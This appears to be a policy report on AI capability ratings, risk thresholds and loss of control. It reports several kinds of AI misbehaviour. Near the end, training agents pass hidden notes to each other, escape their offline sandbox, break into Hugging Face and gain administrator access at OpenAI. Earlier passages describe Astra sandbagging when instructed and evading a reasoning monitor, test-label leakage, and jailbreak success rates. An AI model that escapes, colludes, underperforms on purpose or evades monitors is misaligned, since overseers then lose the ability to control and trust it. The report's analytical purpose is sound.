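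In another internal test with more targets, OpenAI tested Astra and Sol against 22 pieces of software resembling those in its own systems. All but one of the flaws involved were zero-days. Astra succeeded on 10 targets and Sol on one. Astra succeeded on four of the five programs that run other code, five of the 14 that read files, and one of the three that filter network traffic. OpenAI says it doesn't depend on these programs as its main barrier, because further layers of protection surround them.

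The outside evidence comes from Irregular, a company that tests AI models for hacking ability. Its largest test, FrontierCyber, uses real software and hardware. Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges, compared with 34 for Sol. Astra's successes included zero-days (previously unknown flaws) in browsers, mobile phones and cloud databases. One of these flaws could let an attacker read and change any data in a widely used database system without logging in.

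But Irregular saw no attack succeed against a "fully hardened" target, and both models failed all seven of its Elite challenges.

### How far the tests reach

Irregular's finding is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's account that Astra compromised a hardened browser and a hardened operating system within two days. The testers may have meant different things by "hardened". Irregular's "fully hardened" targets may have had protections that OpenAI's lacked, and the first browser build shows that even experts can easily overestimate a target's defences. Differences in Astra's resources may also explain the discrepancy. Irregular tested it without access to the public internet, while OpenAI allowed web access and dozens of parallel copies.

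Outsiders can't tell which explanation is right, because OpenAI has kept the names and settings of its targets secret while their makers repair the flaws. That is a good reason for secrecy, but the secrecy means that the rating depends most on OpenAI's own tests where the outside evidence is weakest.

The table sets the words of the definition against the results.

| Part of the definition | Evidence about Astra | Question for judgement |
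|---|---|---|
| Zero-days with working exploits | Successes against a browser, an operating system and V8; Irregular adds phones and cloud databases | Hardly any |
| "Of all severity levels" | Full control of a computer through its browser, and of an operating system | Must a model show every level, or is the worst enough? |
| "Many" systems | Two expert-led successes in detail, 10 of 22 in the test based on OpenAI's software, and some of Irregular's 86 solved challenges | How many is many? |
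| "Hardened" | Successes in OpenAI's tests; none against Irregular's "fully hardened" targets | How much protection must a target have? |
| "Critical systems" | Successes against software that critical systems often run on | Does breaking a browser show that a model could break into a power grid? |
| "Without human intervention" | Experts set the goal and asked for a second attack on the official browser | Does that count as intervention? |
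| Novel strategies from a high-level goal | 9 of 10 of Irregular's long attack scenarios solved at least once, with an average success rate of 59 percent | Were the strategies novel and the targets hardened? |

The phrase about severity raises the least doubt about the rating. A flaw that gives full control of a machine is about as severe as flaws get, and it would be strange to withhold the rating because a model had not also exploited minor ones. Human intervention raises little doubt either. The experts noticed that the browser was missing protections and Astra apparently did not, but they gave it no technical help in getting past the browser's defenses.

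The word "many" is harder to justify, because OpenAI is generalising from a modest number of successes to a large class of systems. It has some grounds for this, since browsers and operating systems are among the best-defended software in ordinary use. Most hospitals and town councils run something weaker, and a model that can break into a browser can probably break into many of their systems too. The inference is less certain for factory controllers and payment networks, which may run on unusual equipment with no available source code and no internet connection. OpenAI and Irregular describe no successes against such systems, though OpenAI has both in mind when it lists the disasters its safeguards must prevent.

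There is less evidence for the other condition, on novel strategies. Irregular's long scenarios come closest to it. In Irregular's tests of separate skills, Astra succeeded every time at finding and exploiting flaws but only 52 percent of the time at avoiding detection, which a real intruder would need to do in a well-guarded network. OpenAI does not say which of the two conditions Astra met. Its summary of the finding follows the first condition but uses softer wording, which fits Astra's results better than the definition does. Exploits "of all severity levels" in "critical systems" become flaws in "many well-protected systems", and "without human intervention" becomes "without a person guiding each step".

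None of this makes the rating improper under OpenAI's own framework, which allows for "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence". OpenAI does not cite a cut-off score in explaining the cyber rating. Applying the rating too early would lose OpenAI some weeks and some computing power, but applying it too late could leave a model that can break into almost anything running without the protections it needs. OpenAI should therefore interpret "many" broadly.

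That policy makes sense for deciding on safeguards, but it makes the rating weaker evidence in Congress, because OpenAI had good reason to err on the side of applying it early. The results behind the rating are stronger evidence. By itself, in a day or two, Astra found previously unknown flaws in a current browser and a current operating system and turned them into working attacks. That is a dangerous capability in any ordinary sense of the words, whether or not it extends to "many hardened critical systems".

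### Where Astra stayed below Critical

OpenAI's assessment is more numerical in biology and chemistry, where it gave Astra the lower rating, High. The company sets an indicative threshold for each automated test in advance. A score above it suggests the model may have reached a capability threshold and leads to a closer look. In biology, High means that a model could meaningfully help a novice create a known threat. Critical means that it could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new one, or could complete the whole process itself when connected to laboratory equipment.

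OpenAI reports these scores and cut-offs:

| Test | Level | Astra | Cut-off | Basis of the cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | High | 55.8% (63.1%) | 31% | 80th percentile of experts |
| Published protocols | High | 41.4% (45.4%) | 54% | 80th percentile of experts |
| Tacit knowledge | High | 63.3% (90.0%) | 80% | Experts' most common answers |
| Unpublished protocols | High | 48.4% (63.5%) | 36.4% | 80th percentile of experts |
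| Packaging prediction | Critical | 0.528 | 0.600 | Guidance from experts inside and outside OpenAI |
| Protein function | Critical | 0.40 | 0.60 | Internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts |
| Cell entry | Critical | 0.45 | 0.75 | The same |
| Co-evolution (lower is better) | Critical | 12.58 | 9.40 | The same, plus a simple baseline |

The figures in brackets count every refusal as a correct answer. OpenAI does this because Astra's safety training makes it decline many questions it might be able to answer. On the 60-question tacit-knowledge test, this raises Astra's score from 38 to 54, moving it from below the cut-off to above it. For the Critical tests, OpenAI also used a version of Astra trained not to refuse. Where OpenAI reports results for both versions, the table gives the better one.

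With refusals counted as successes, Astra passed three of the four cut-offs for High and none of the four for Critical. OpenAI calls the High rating precautionary and says studies of people doing real laboratory work could still change it.

### Choosing a cut-off

In its tests for the High rating, OpenAI mostly compares the model with people. On the virology test, 36 experts scored 22.1 percent on average, and an expert at the 78th percentile scored 30.8 percent. OpenAI rounded that up to 31 percent to estimate the 80th percentile. A model that scores above that threshold does better than about four in five experts.

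Using the 80th percentile of scientists' scores as the standard is easy to understand and lets everyone make the same comparison, but the result depends on which scientists took the test. Only 12 set the standard for the unpublished protocols, so the 80th percentile there is roughly the score of the third-best person. There is also no obvious reason to choose the 80th percentile over the 50th or the 95th. The risk threshold itself concerns help for novices, who might fail in the laboratory even with an excellent adviser or succeed with a mediocre one.

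For Critical, OpenAI has no such group of people to compare with, because the tests require predictions that experts don't normally make by hand. On the packaging test, a basic method that uses a freely available protein model scores 0.288, which gives a baseline for an easy score. The cut-off should be well above that, but the baseline doesn't show how far above, and OpenAI settled on 0.600 after taking advice. For the three newest tests, it combined internal discussion with the survey of 14 outside experts. OpenAI says setting a threshold is "difficult" for each of these three tests, and it calls all four cut-offs preliminary.

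Astra came nearest to a cut-off on the packaging test, where it scored 0.528. The older model, Sol, had scored 0.529, so Astra showed no progress there. On protein function, Astra scored 0.40, up from Sol's 0.30 but well below the cut-off of 0.60. If the experts had favoured a cut-off of 0.40, Astra would have reached it with the same ability. The cut-offs are better treated as triggers for caution than as measurements of danger. The tests use harmless or less dangerous stand-ins for the work of creating a new pathogen, so nobody knows whether a model that scored 0.61 could really help with that work.

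The tests can also be flawed. In one that OpenAI has now retired, the model had to pick out working proteins from groups of five candidates, without being told that exactly one in each group worked. Some interim versions of the model inferred this from a label in the test's software containing "single_true". The final Astra scored zero against a cut-off of 30 percent, so the leak did not cause a false alarm, but a higher score could have come from reading labels instead of understanding biology. OpenAI is also retiring a test of DNA design, on which Astra scored 11.27 percent against a cut-off of 90 percent. The answer key was another computer model's predictions, so a high score might have meant only that Astra had learned to copy that model's mistakes.

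A low score is informative only if the model tried. When OpenAI instructed Astra to do badly on a quiz about dangerous knowledge, its accuracy fell from 84.8 to 68.9 percent. When OpenAI also told it to hide what it was doing, a monitor that read its reasoning detected the behaviour in fewer than 11 percent of cases. OpenAI had asked for this behaviour, so the experiment does not show that Astra held back on the biology tests. It does make the biology verdict less secure than the cyber one, because a model could deliberately fail to predict how a protein behaves but could not fake a working attack on a browser.

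SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies catastrophic biological risks, tested Astra separately and also found mixed results. Astra scored 57.8 percent on SecureBio's virology test, the highest score SecureBio had seen. It scored about the same as Sol on a second test and worse on a third.

### What the rating sets off

High and Critical differ mainly in when OpenAI must have safeguards in place. A High model needs them before release, while a Critical model also needs them during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. For Critical models, the framework also requires OpenAI to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. Sanders quoted this promise in August.

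OpenAI stopped only part of the work, so whether it kept its commitment depends on how strictly one reads it. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a two-week pause in one kind of training for the company's latest models. OpenAI later said this pause followed the Hugging Face intrusion. On 18 August, a significant number of Astra workloads were still on hold, as was the largest planned training run, which restarted on 28 August. On 1 September, OpenAI was still holding back some small experimental runs, but it had continued other smaller-scale work under stricter controls since the two-week pause.

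Under those controls, OpenAI encrypted the saved copies of Astra, isolated the computers that run code written by the model, and began to monitor every use of Astra with tools. If the monitors detect a likely breach of an important security boundary, they page the staff responsible, who are expected to stop the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20 percent to the computing cost of the monitored work.

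The written standard was less complete. In April 2025 OpenAI expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical, but Astra reached it before the update. On 28 September, almost four weeks after the rating, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* still described a framework for codifying its training safeguards as work in progress. A strict reader could conclude that OpenAI had no Critical standard in August and should have stopped developing Astra. OpenAI can reply that the requirements it imposed that month were the standard, and that the framework requires it to specify safeguards, not to publish a finished rulebook. That reply is reasonable, but it makes the promise to "halt further development" much weaker than it sounds.

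The decision to release Astra was separate from the rating and depended on whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. On the advice of an internal group, OpenAI's leadership decided that they did. The decision was less hurried than the two days between the rating and the release suggest, because OpenAI had been strengthening Astra's safeguards since at least 7 August.

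Astra's responses to different customers illustrate the difference between capability and risk. OpenAI measured how often the model completes a request for a proof-of-concept exploit, a demonstration that a flaw is real. It did so 2.4 percent of the time with ordinary access and 92 percent of the time with Daybreak Blue, a version for vetted defenders. The Critical rating applies to the underlying ability, which is the same in both cases. OpenAI based its decision to release Astra on the 2.4 percent figure, the monitoring, the account bans and its finding that Astra was better aligned than Sol.

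Safeguards of this kind sometimes fail. OpenAI tested Astra against a set of jailbreaks, which are prompts that try to trick a model into helping with a forbidden request. It reported that Astra refused 91.5 percent of the time, compared with 59 percent for Sol. Other layers of protection have to catch the rest, about one in twelve. Four outside companies tried to break the whole system and found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria for a serious one. OpenAI's own testers did find new tricks that got help with building exploits, and the company added further protections in response. It concedes that some jailbreaks that work across many kinds of request probably exist for any model like this. So "sufficiently" means that OpenAI accepts some remaining risk. The Critical rating doesn't show whether that risk is too high, because it describes the model before OpenAI adds any safeguards.

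OpenAI's ratings used to work differently. Under the first version of the framework, from December 2023, OpenAI also scored models after mitigation and allowed further development only if that score was "high" or lower. A model still rated "critical" after mitigation was one whose dangers the company had failed to contain. People who remember the older scheme, or who take the word at face value, will think "Critical" means something much more alarming than OpenAI now intends.

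### Other companies and the next model

The "Critical" level is also specific to OpenAI. Anthropic's May 2025 safety policy had formal capability thresholds for weapons of mass destruction and AI research, but for cybersecurity it committed only to continued assessment. Google DeepMind's September 2025 policy did have a cyber threshold, based on whether a model helps people with high-impact attacks enough to increase expected harm at a severe scale, so applying it requires an estimate of harm. OpenAI's conditions are more concrete than either company's and concern what the model can do alone. Under these policies, a model with Astra's abilities could be rated Critical at OpenAI, exceed a differently worded threshold at Google DeepMind, and have no formal cyber rating at Anthropic, so a legislator can't rank the three companies' models by comparing their labels.

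A Critical rating is no longer exceptional at OpenAI. The company released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol on 17 November and rated both Critical in cybersecurity and High in biology, according to passages quoted in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026). GPT-6.2 Astra is also the first model OpenAI has released at the High level for AI self-improvement. In OpenAI's framework, that level is equivalent to giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant. The first Astra fell short of that level in September, although it solved 32 of 41 real bugs from OpenAI's research that had taken experienced staff hours or days.

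Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, praised OpenAI for admitting the self-improvement rating "rather than dodging". He doubts that the new models should be rated Critical in biology but is not confident in that view, partly because he worries that models may deliberately underperform on tests.

SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) supports the lower rating, since it found mixed changes in biological ability and no distinct step up. Its most important finding was a fault in the safeguards, which even an accurate capability rating would not have revealed. With the outer layer of filters switched off, an early version of GPT-6.2 Astra rarely refused requests for help evading the screening of biological orders. Earlier models had refused such requests in the same conditions. SecureBio told OpenAI, which supplied an updated version that refused every time.

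## Should a capability count before harm has occurred?

OpenAI's repair of GPT-6.2 Astra's refusals lowered the chance that somebody would use the model's knowledge of biology to hurt people, but it was not meant to change that knowledge. Legislators who want limits on capability and sceptics who want to see damage first disagree about how closely capability is linked to harm.

### From capability to harm

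Suppose a model can write a working attack on a hospital's network. Before anyone gets hurt, somebody has to want to attack the hospital, unless the model acts without instructions. That person needs access to the model, through an account, a stolen copy or published weights, and has to get past the safeguards. The hospital also has to be running software that the attack works on, so the attack fails if its staff have already patched the flaw.

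The distinction between capability thresholds and risk thresholds comes from *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024), a paper written at the Centre for the Governance of AI. The paper calls capability an imperfect proxy for risk, because risk also depends on how many malicious people there are, how able and willing they are to use the model, and how well society has prepared. It also notes that OpenAI's 2023 framework called its capability levels "risk thresholds", so the two terms were already being confused before the headlines about Astra.

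A model can cross a capability threshold while the risk stays low, for example if the developer keeps it on isolated computers and lets only a dozen vetted people use it. Risk can also rise without any model improving, as when a company opens a restricted model to the public or a new jailbreak spreads. If somebody publishes a model's weights, the developer can no longer monitor or ban users, and anyone with some skill can train the model to stop refusing harmful requests.

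Anthropic offers one capability under two sets of safeguards, much as OpenAI does with Astra. According to mythos.one's *How to Use Claude Mythos*, an unofficial guide, the company describes Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 as the same model. Fable, which is open to the public, declines high-risk requests about cybersecurity and the life sciences or hands them to other Claude models. Mythos relaxes those safeguards for vetted defenders and researchers. Legislators can't use a capability threshold to determine which is riskier, since Fable has more users but Mythos has fewer safeguards.

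### A calculation with invented numbers

The steps from capability to harm can be written as a multiplication:

*expected loss per year = attempts per year × chance of passing the safeguards × chance of then succeeding × loss per success*

Every figure in this example is invented. Criminals try 10,000 times a year to use a model for break-ins. The safeguards stop 99 percent of the attempts, which leaves 100. Two percent of those succeed, so there are two break-ins, and each costs the victim $5 million. The expected loss is $10 million a year. Suppose a government has set its risk threshold, the most it will accept in losses from attacks of this kind, at $50 million a year.

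The table changes one factor at a time.

| What changes | Attempts | Pass safeguards | Then succeed | Loss per success | Expected loss per year | Risk threshold ($50 million) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10,000 | 1% | 2% | $5 million | $10 million | Not crossed |
| The model gets three times as good at break-ins | 10,000 | 1% | 6% | $5 million | $30 million | Not crossed |
| The developer widens access | 100,000 | 1% | 2% | $5 million | $100 million | Crossed |
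| A jailbreak spreads | 10,000 | 8% | 2% | $5 million | $80 million | Crossed |
| Somebody publishes the weights | 10,000 | 100% | 2% | $5 million | $1 billion | Crossed |
| Criminals pick richer targets | 10,000 | 1% | 2% | $50 million | $100 million | Crossed |
| Targets patch faster | 10,000 | 1% | 0.5% | $5 million | $2.5 million | Not crossed |

The model is more capable in only one row, and the loss in that row stays within the limit. Wider access, a jailbreak, published weights and richer targets each push the loss over the limit without any change in the model's capability.

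In practice the factors move together. A model that is three times as good at break-ins will attract more criminals and let them attack richer targets. If the number of attempts and the loss per break-in also tripled, the expected loss would be 27 times as large, or $270 million. This is a good reason to watch capability even though it is only one of several factors.

The calculation also leaves out what criminals would have done anyway. If they could have managed three-quarters of these break-ins with other tools, the model adds only $2.5 million a year to the loss. Koessler and colleagues think that for existing dangers such as cybercrime, a limit should usually apply to this increase, but they point out that nobody has settled which baseline to measure it from. If every company counts its competitors' models among the tools criminals already have, each can call its own contribution small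 while the total loss keeps growing.

An average also doesn't distinguish frequent small losses from a rare catastrophe. Two thefts of $5 million every year and a one-in-a-thousand yearly chance of a $10 billion disaster have the same expected loss, but few people would consider them equally acceptable. Many regulators therefore set separate limits for accidents that kill one person and accidents that kill many.

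The biggest difficulty is that nobody knows the inputs. If each of the four estimates could be three times too high or too low, the true loss could be anywhere from about $120,000 to $810 million a year. A $50 million limit would then be little help in deciding whether to release the model.

For this reason, Koessler and colleagues recommend that companies use risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, then base decisions mainly on the capability thresholds. In the example, the expected loss reaches $50 million when 10 percent of the attacks that pass the safeguards succeed. Evaluators could work out which test results correspond to that success rate and treat them as the capability threshold. The estimate would still be rough, but people would have argued about it before a finished model was ready for release.

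Governments have since moved slightly towards risk thresholds with Europe's Code of Practice and the proposed FRONTIER Act, but neither sets a numerical limit on the likelihood of a disaster.

### What aviation and nuclear power do

Other dangerous industries have numerical risk limits. In American aviation, the chance of a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. A fleet that flew 50 million hours a year at exactly that rate would expect one such failure every 20 years. British nuclear regulators call a risk of death to a member of the public unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant-year and broadly acceptable below one in a million. In many industries, operators whose risk falls between two such limits must keep reducing it until further measures would cost grossly more than they are worth.

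All of these regulators act before a crash or a meltdown happens. Casar therefore has good reason to say that other industries don't let companies choose their own tolerance for risk, and it is normal for a legislator to want to act before there are victims.

The method is harder to apply to AI than the principle. Aircraft engineers can run an engine until it breaks, and they have many years of flight records. Koessler and colleagues note that AI has few past incidents, so estimates have to come from risk models and expert judgement. Human attackers also make AI risk harder to estimate than engine failure, because they time their attacks to do the most damage and change methods when a defence works.

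The potential harm from an AI model is also less tied to a location. American nuclear regulators consider individuals within one mile of a plant and the population within 50 miles, while a hacker can use a model against a target anywhere in the world. Models can also be harder to withdraw. An aviation authority can ground every aircraft of a faulty type, but nobody can recall model weights that thousands of people have downloaded.

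Even established industries disagree about how much risk is acceptable. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey in which the tolerated frequency of an accident killing 1,000 people ranged from one in a million per year to one in 100 billion per year. A legislator who wanted to copy another industry's safety standard would have to choose among limits that differ by a factor of up to 100,000.

### Acting early or waiting for damage

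People who would act on capability before harm occurs worry mostly about time. Software makers may need months to find and fix flaws in their products, and many customers take longer to install the fixes. In OpenAI's tests, Astra needed a day or two to break into a browser. If defenders start preparing only after the first large attack, they will not be ready for the second, and probably not for the third. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, by the AI policy think tank IAPS, therefore urges policymakers to treat AI's growing cyber abilities as "a national security risk requiring urgent action".

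Some harms also can't be reversed. A bank can repay stolen money, but nobody can recall a pathogen that has begun to spread.

A government that waits for harm must also wait for data on it. The FBI published its first tally of losses involving AI in April 2026, the same month Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, but the tally covered 2025. A government that relied on it would have judged the new model by what criminals had done with older ones.

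One argument for waiting is that evaluators often run their tests on networks with no staff watching for intruders, while a real attacker has to deal with alarms, odd configurations and staff who disconnect machines. Koessler and colleagues favour thresholds but concede that companies have mostly looked at whether a capability could cause large-scale harm and much less at how likely that is. They warn that this can make the thresholds too strict, because attackers may lack access or society may have strengthened its defences.

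Early limits also have drawbacks. In July, restrictions on American models' cyber abilities left Hugging Face to defend itself with Chinese models. A limit set too early may also target the wrong ability, and a company that has spent a year complying with it has less time to address the danger that does arise.

How much a false alarm matters depends on the remedy. If Anthropic holds back a model for two months and the alarm proves false, it loses some revenue and its customers wait. If Congress permanently bans a class of models, nobody will be allowed to build the models that might show the ban was a mistake. A capability finding is therefore enough to justify restricted access, extra monitoring or a short delay, but it is weak support for a permanent ban.

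Whether to wait for harm before counting a capability depends partly on the kind of harm. Waiting is defensible for ordinary fraud, because the early losses are small compared with the eventual total and investigators learn from them. Waiting is a poor policy for dangers whose first instance could be the worst.

### The restriction of Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic put the precautionary argument into practice on 7 April, when it restricted access to Mythos Preview because of what the model could do, without waiting for anyone to misuse it. It gave the model only to selected organisations, including Amazon, Apple, Microsoft and Cisco, in a programme called Project Glasswing. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Limits Mythos Model Release in Bid to Stave Off Hacks* (2026) reported the company's concern that the model might power cyberattacks if software makers could not first test it against their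 own defences. The software developer Willison (2026) agreed with the decision the same day in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary*.

The British government's AI Security Institute tested the model soon afterwards. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes "a step up over previous frontier models", with significant improvement in simulated attacks that take many steps. But the journalist Quinn reported that the institute could not determine whether Mythos could attack well-defended systems. Sceptics also argued that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 seemed about as good as Mythos on many tests, and its launch had not led to a catastrophe.

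In June, the research group Epoch AI gathered the public evidence in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), which treats finding flaws and exploiting them as separate abilities, though Anthropic had announced them together. For exploitation, Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks into one index and found Mythos roughly seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025. The uncertainty is wide, from three to 13 months, but even the low end is a jump above the trend. In one of the British institute's simulated networks, Mythos completed the whole attack in three of ten attempts, and no other model ever completed it.

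Epoch AI also explained why GPT-5.5 had looked equal to Mythos. Some comparisons used an early version of Mythos that was weaker than the one Anthropic gave its partners, and others used tests on which both models scored close to the maximum. GPT-5.5 was only two or three months ahead of the trend, so its quiet launch is evidence about a weaker model than Mythos.

The evidence on finding flaws is more ambiguous. Across 21 notable organisations, the number of serious flaws on record was 142 percent above the 2025 baseline in April and 262 percent above in May. But Anthropic had offered Glasswing's members up to $100 million in credits, and a large enough search with older models might have found many of the same flaws. Mythos found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms in curl, a widely used and heavily audited code library that its maintainers had already scanned with other AI tools.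 Epoch AI concluded that earlier models were already very good at this work, and that Mythos's advantage was probably that it raised fewer false alarms and better judged which flaws were serious.

An attacker may not need a model that can discover new flaws, which is the ability that remains in doubt. Software makers publish flaws when they repair them, and many organisations are slow to install the repairs. Someone with a model that turns known flaws into working attacks can attack those organisations. Epoch AI expected that if Mythos's abilities became widely available, everyone would have to patch much faster to avoid a big increase in successful attacks.

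The absence of a disaster in the spring doesn't show whether the restriction was justified, because Anthropic had withheld the model from the people most likely to cause one. The surge in discovered flaws is better evidence that it was. It hardly matters to defenders whether the model or the $100 million led to those discoveries, as long as somebody repairs the flaws. The restriction's effect was also temporary, since a public model of the same class followed within months. Acting on capability in this case imposed little burden and probably did some good, but that gives little support for acting on capability when the burden would be much greater.

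### What AI-enabled attacks have cost so far

In *5 Takes on Mythos*, the commentator Fox points out that the International AI Safety Report discussed cyber risk in largely hypothetical terms in 2025, while the 2026 edition covers actual incidents, such as semi-autonomous attacks by state-level actors. It is harder to establish how much damage such incidents cause.

The best official count of internet crime involving AI is in the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), which compiles complaints from the public. In 2025, 22,364 complaints involved AI, with losses of $893 million. They accounted for about 2 percent of all complaints and 4 percent of the $20.9 billion lost. The average loss for these complaints was about $40,000, nearly twice the average for all complaints.

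Most of this was fraud. iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats* reports that investment scams accounted for $632 million of the AI-related losses. Faking a convincing voice or producing a steady supply of affectionate messages doesn't require a model that can break into a hardened browser. OpenAI's Critical level in cybersecurity describes a different skill, so it would not have caught any of this.

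The FBI says its figures for AI may be too low, and SecureWorld's *FBI* (2026) calls the $893 million "a floor, not a ceiling". This is probably right, because many victims never report a crime and many who do can't tell that AI was involved, though some may blame AI for a scam that a person ran by hand. beSpacific's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026) cites a Consumer Federation of America estimate of $6.3 billion for AI-enabled fraud. That is about seven times the FBI's figure, and the federation's estimate for all online crime is also about seven times the FBI's. The federation seems to have assumed that victims of AI fraud under-report as much as victims of other online crime.

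Insurers' records are more recent. Woods (2026) writes in *AI Is Changing Cybercrime* that the overall frequency of cyber claims at the insurer Coalition stayed fairly stable from 2022 through 2025. Claims for compromised business email were the exception, rising 30 percent in late 2025 and continuing to rise in 2026. Woods sees growing evidence that AI automation contributed. Criminals used to search stolen inboxes by hand for something worth money, and AI can now do it for them. In one 2026 Coalition claim, an employee sent $190,000 to Hong Kong after a video call with a deepfake of a chief executive.

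*Overwhelmed Cyber Firms Turn Away Hack Victims as AI-Powered Attacks Surge* (Satter, 2026) describes a Reuters survey of 16 companies in incident response, technology and insurance. Most reported dramatic increases in breaches in October, and many put the rise between 30 and 100 percent. The security industry calls the month "Black October". On October 29 alone, the Israeli firm Sygnia turned away as many victims as it had from January to June. According to *AI Advances Coincide With Sharp Rise in Cyber Incidents, Marsh Data Shows* (Insurance Journal, 2026), clients of the insurance broker Marsh reported 105 incidents in the last two weeks of October, compared with 48 in the last two weeks of May.

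Cybersecurity companies benefit from alarm about hackers, but they lose revenue when they turn away customers, so they probably aren't doing it for publicity. EconoTimes' *Cybersecurity Response Capacity Tightens as October Incident Volumes Rise* (2026) reports that attacks at Sygnia tripled from a year earlier, while some other firms stayed near the previous year's levels.

The share that AI caused is even less certain. A Marsh executive said AI could be blamed for "a significant number" of the incidents but gave no figure. Experts in the Reuters survey pointed to freely available tools that let models carry out long operations almost alone. If they are right, part of October's damage came from wider access to abilities that already existed, as in the invented example where attempts rise tenfold. Weak defences contributed too. Hengesbaugh's *Companies face cyber pain as hackers press AI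 advantage* quotes the Wall Street Journal's description of corporate networks as "riddled with cracks in old software or forgotten systems".

October's largest loss, the theft of $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance on the 29th, shows how hard it is to assign blame. Roberts (2026), in *Binance will survive the $6.3 billion hack*, attributes the theft to North Korea and puts the net loss at roughly $3.8 billion, after other companies froze about $2.5 billion of the stolen funds. The net loss is several times the $1 billion at which the state laws can treat an event as catastrophic, but those laws apply only if a frontier model contributed. Roberts finds no evidence that AI agents directly carried out the attack, though he suspects that the thieves used AI to improve their methods.

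By 3 November Binance had reported that the intruders spent months on the operation and used a tampered download for developers, a fake recruitment process and Binance's internal AI tools to reach the devices of engineers who worked on its wallets (EconoTimes, *Binance Traces $6.34 Billion Theft to Months-Long Intrusion Campaign*, 2026). So AI did play a part, but it was the victim's own AI, and the thieves still needed a way in. It would be wrong to attribute all or none of the $6.3 billion loss to AI, and nobody has published a reasonable way to divide it.

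Even much smaller harms from AI are hard to confirm. *AI Losses Are Hiding Inside Other Insurance Claims, Allianz Says* (Hinton, 2026) reports that businesses rank AI as their second-biggest risk, but it is not among the top 20 causes in claims data. Allianz says confirmed losses remain relatively low but are often under-reported and hard to attribute, because they are recorded under headings such as cyber or product liability. Most insurers are not yet set up to track claims that AI caused, so a legislator who insists on confirmed losses before acting would be relying on records that few insurers keep.

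## Is loss of control supported by present evidence?

The failures that alarmed Congress in the summer are much better documented than October's hacks. Developers keep transcripts of what their agents do in tests, often with the agents' written reasoning, so investigators can usually tell which model did what. People mostly agree on what happened but disagree about whether the failures count as loss of control, partly because they define the term differently.

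In a paper for Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) compared the main definitions of loss of control. Europe's Code of Practice refers to "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". By that standard, loss of control has arguably happened already, since a user whose AI system cheats on a test has failed to direct it reliably. The International AI Safety Report, which a large group of experts writes for governments, uses a much stricter definition, under which systems must operate outside anyone's control, "with no clear path to regaining control". The Hawley–Blumenthal bill's definition is broader than either and includes any system that "operates beyond the scope intended by human designers or operators". Two people could therefore agree on every detail of an incident but disagree about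 whether it was loss of control.

### Deviation, bounded loss and strict loss

Stix and colleagues try to settle this by degree. They reviewed 130 publications, found 40 scenarios that fitted at least one of four official definitions, and could estimate the economic damage in 12 of them. They then proposed three categories:

- **Deviation:** the event causes some harm or inconvenience, and people can contain it fairly easily.
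- **Bounded loss of control:** the event causes great damage, and people can contain it only with difficulty and perhaps at great cost.
- **Strict loss of control:** the event is permanent and as severe as possible, such as human extinction.

The categories differ in severity and persistence. Severity is how many people an event affects and how badly. Persistence is how hard the harm is to stop, which involves stopping both the AI system and whatever it has set off. For example, switching off a model that had helped somebody release a pathogen would not stop the infection.

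Stix and colleagues draw the line between deviation and bounded loss at about $1.4 billion in damage. They started from a 2011 American government assessment, which treated a cyberattack on data as a national-level event if it cost at least $1 billion, and adjusted that figure for inflation. All 12 of their scenarios far exceed the line. The least damaging would cost $30 billion, and four end in extinction.

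The method uses the same dollar estimate for persistence as for severity, so it can't distinguish an expensive accident that ends in an hour from a cheap nuisance that nobody can stop. Real incidents differ in this way, so it makes sense to judge their severity and persistence separately.

An agent needs ability, tendency and opportunity to act outside its authority. OpenAI's Critical rating is about ability. Tendency is how often a model would overstep if it could, and alignment training is supposed to reduce it. Opportunity is the access and permissions people give the model, such as internet access, passwords and permission to act without asking. When a model has both ability and opportunity, safety depends entirely on its tendency. Stix and colleagues think researchers understand ability and tendency too poorly to depend on them, and they advise governments to start by limiting opportunity.

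### The break-in at Hugging Face

The most serious known case began inside OpenAI two months before anyone outside the company heard of it. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces it to May, when agents in training runs found they could leave notes for one another in a shared store of software packages. OpenAI had meant these agents to work alone and offline. Later that month, some of them used the same store to get onto the internet and told the others how to do it.

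In early July the agents' activity crashed the store. OpenAI's security team rebuilt it, which wiped the message board, and the company resumed its tests of hacking ability. By 8 July, the day OpenAI recorded the rebuild as finished, agents were online again and had a new message board.

Most of the agents involved were copies of an internal research model about the size of GPT-5.6 Sol. When they got stuck on tasks from the hacking test ExploitGym, they looked for answers elsewhere. Between 10 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face using leaked credentials and previously unknown flaws. They ran code on dozens of its servers, took full control of one and obtained a limited amount of private data. Then they turned back to OpenAI's own network and gained administrator access to a research cluster.

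OpenAI had run these tests without the safeguards it applies to its public products. It had monitors that read agents' reasoning but had not switched them on for these evaluations. A security alert on 19 July led staff to the agents, and the next day they connected them to the attack Hugging Face had announced four days earlier. One team at OpenAI had seen the message board and the unauthorised internet access in late May, but the people who dealt with the July outage did not know about the board or understand what it meant.

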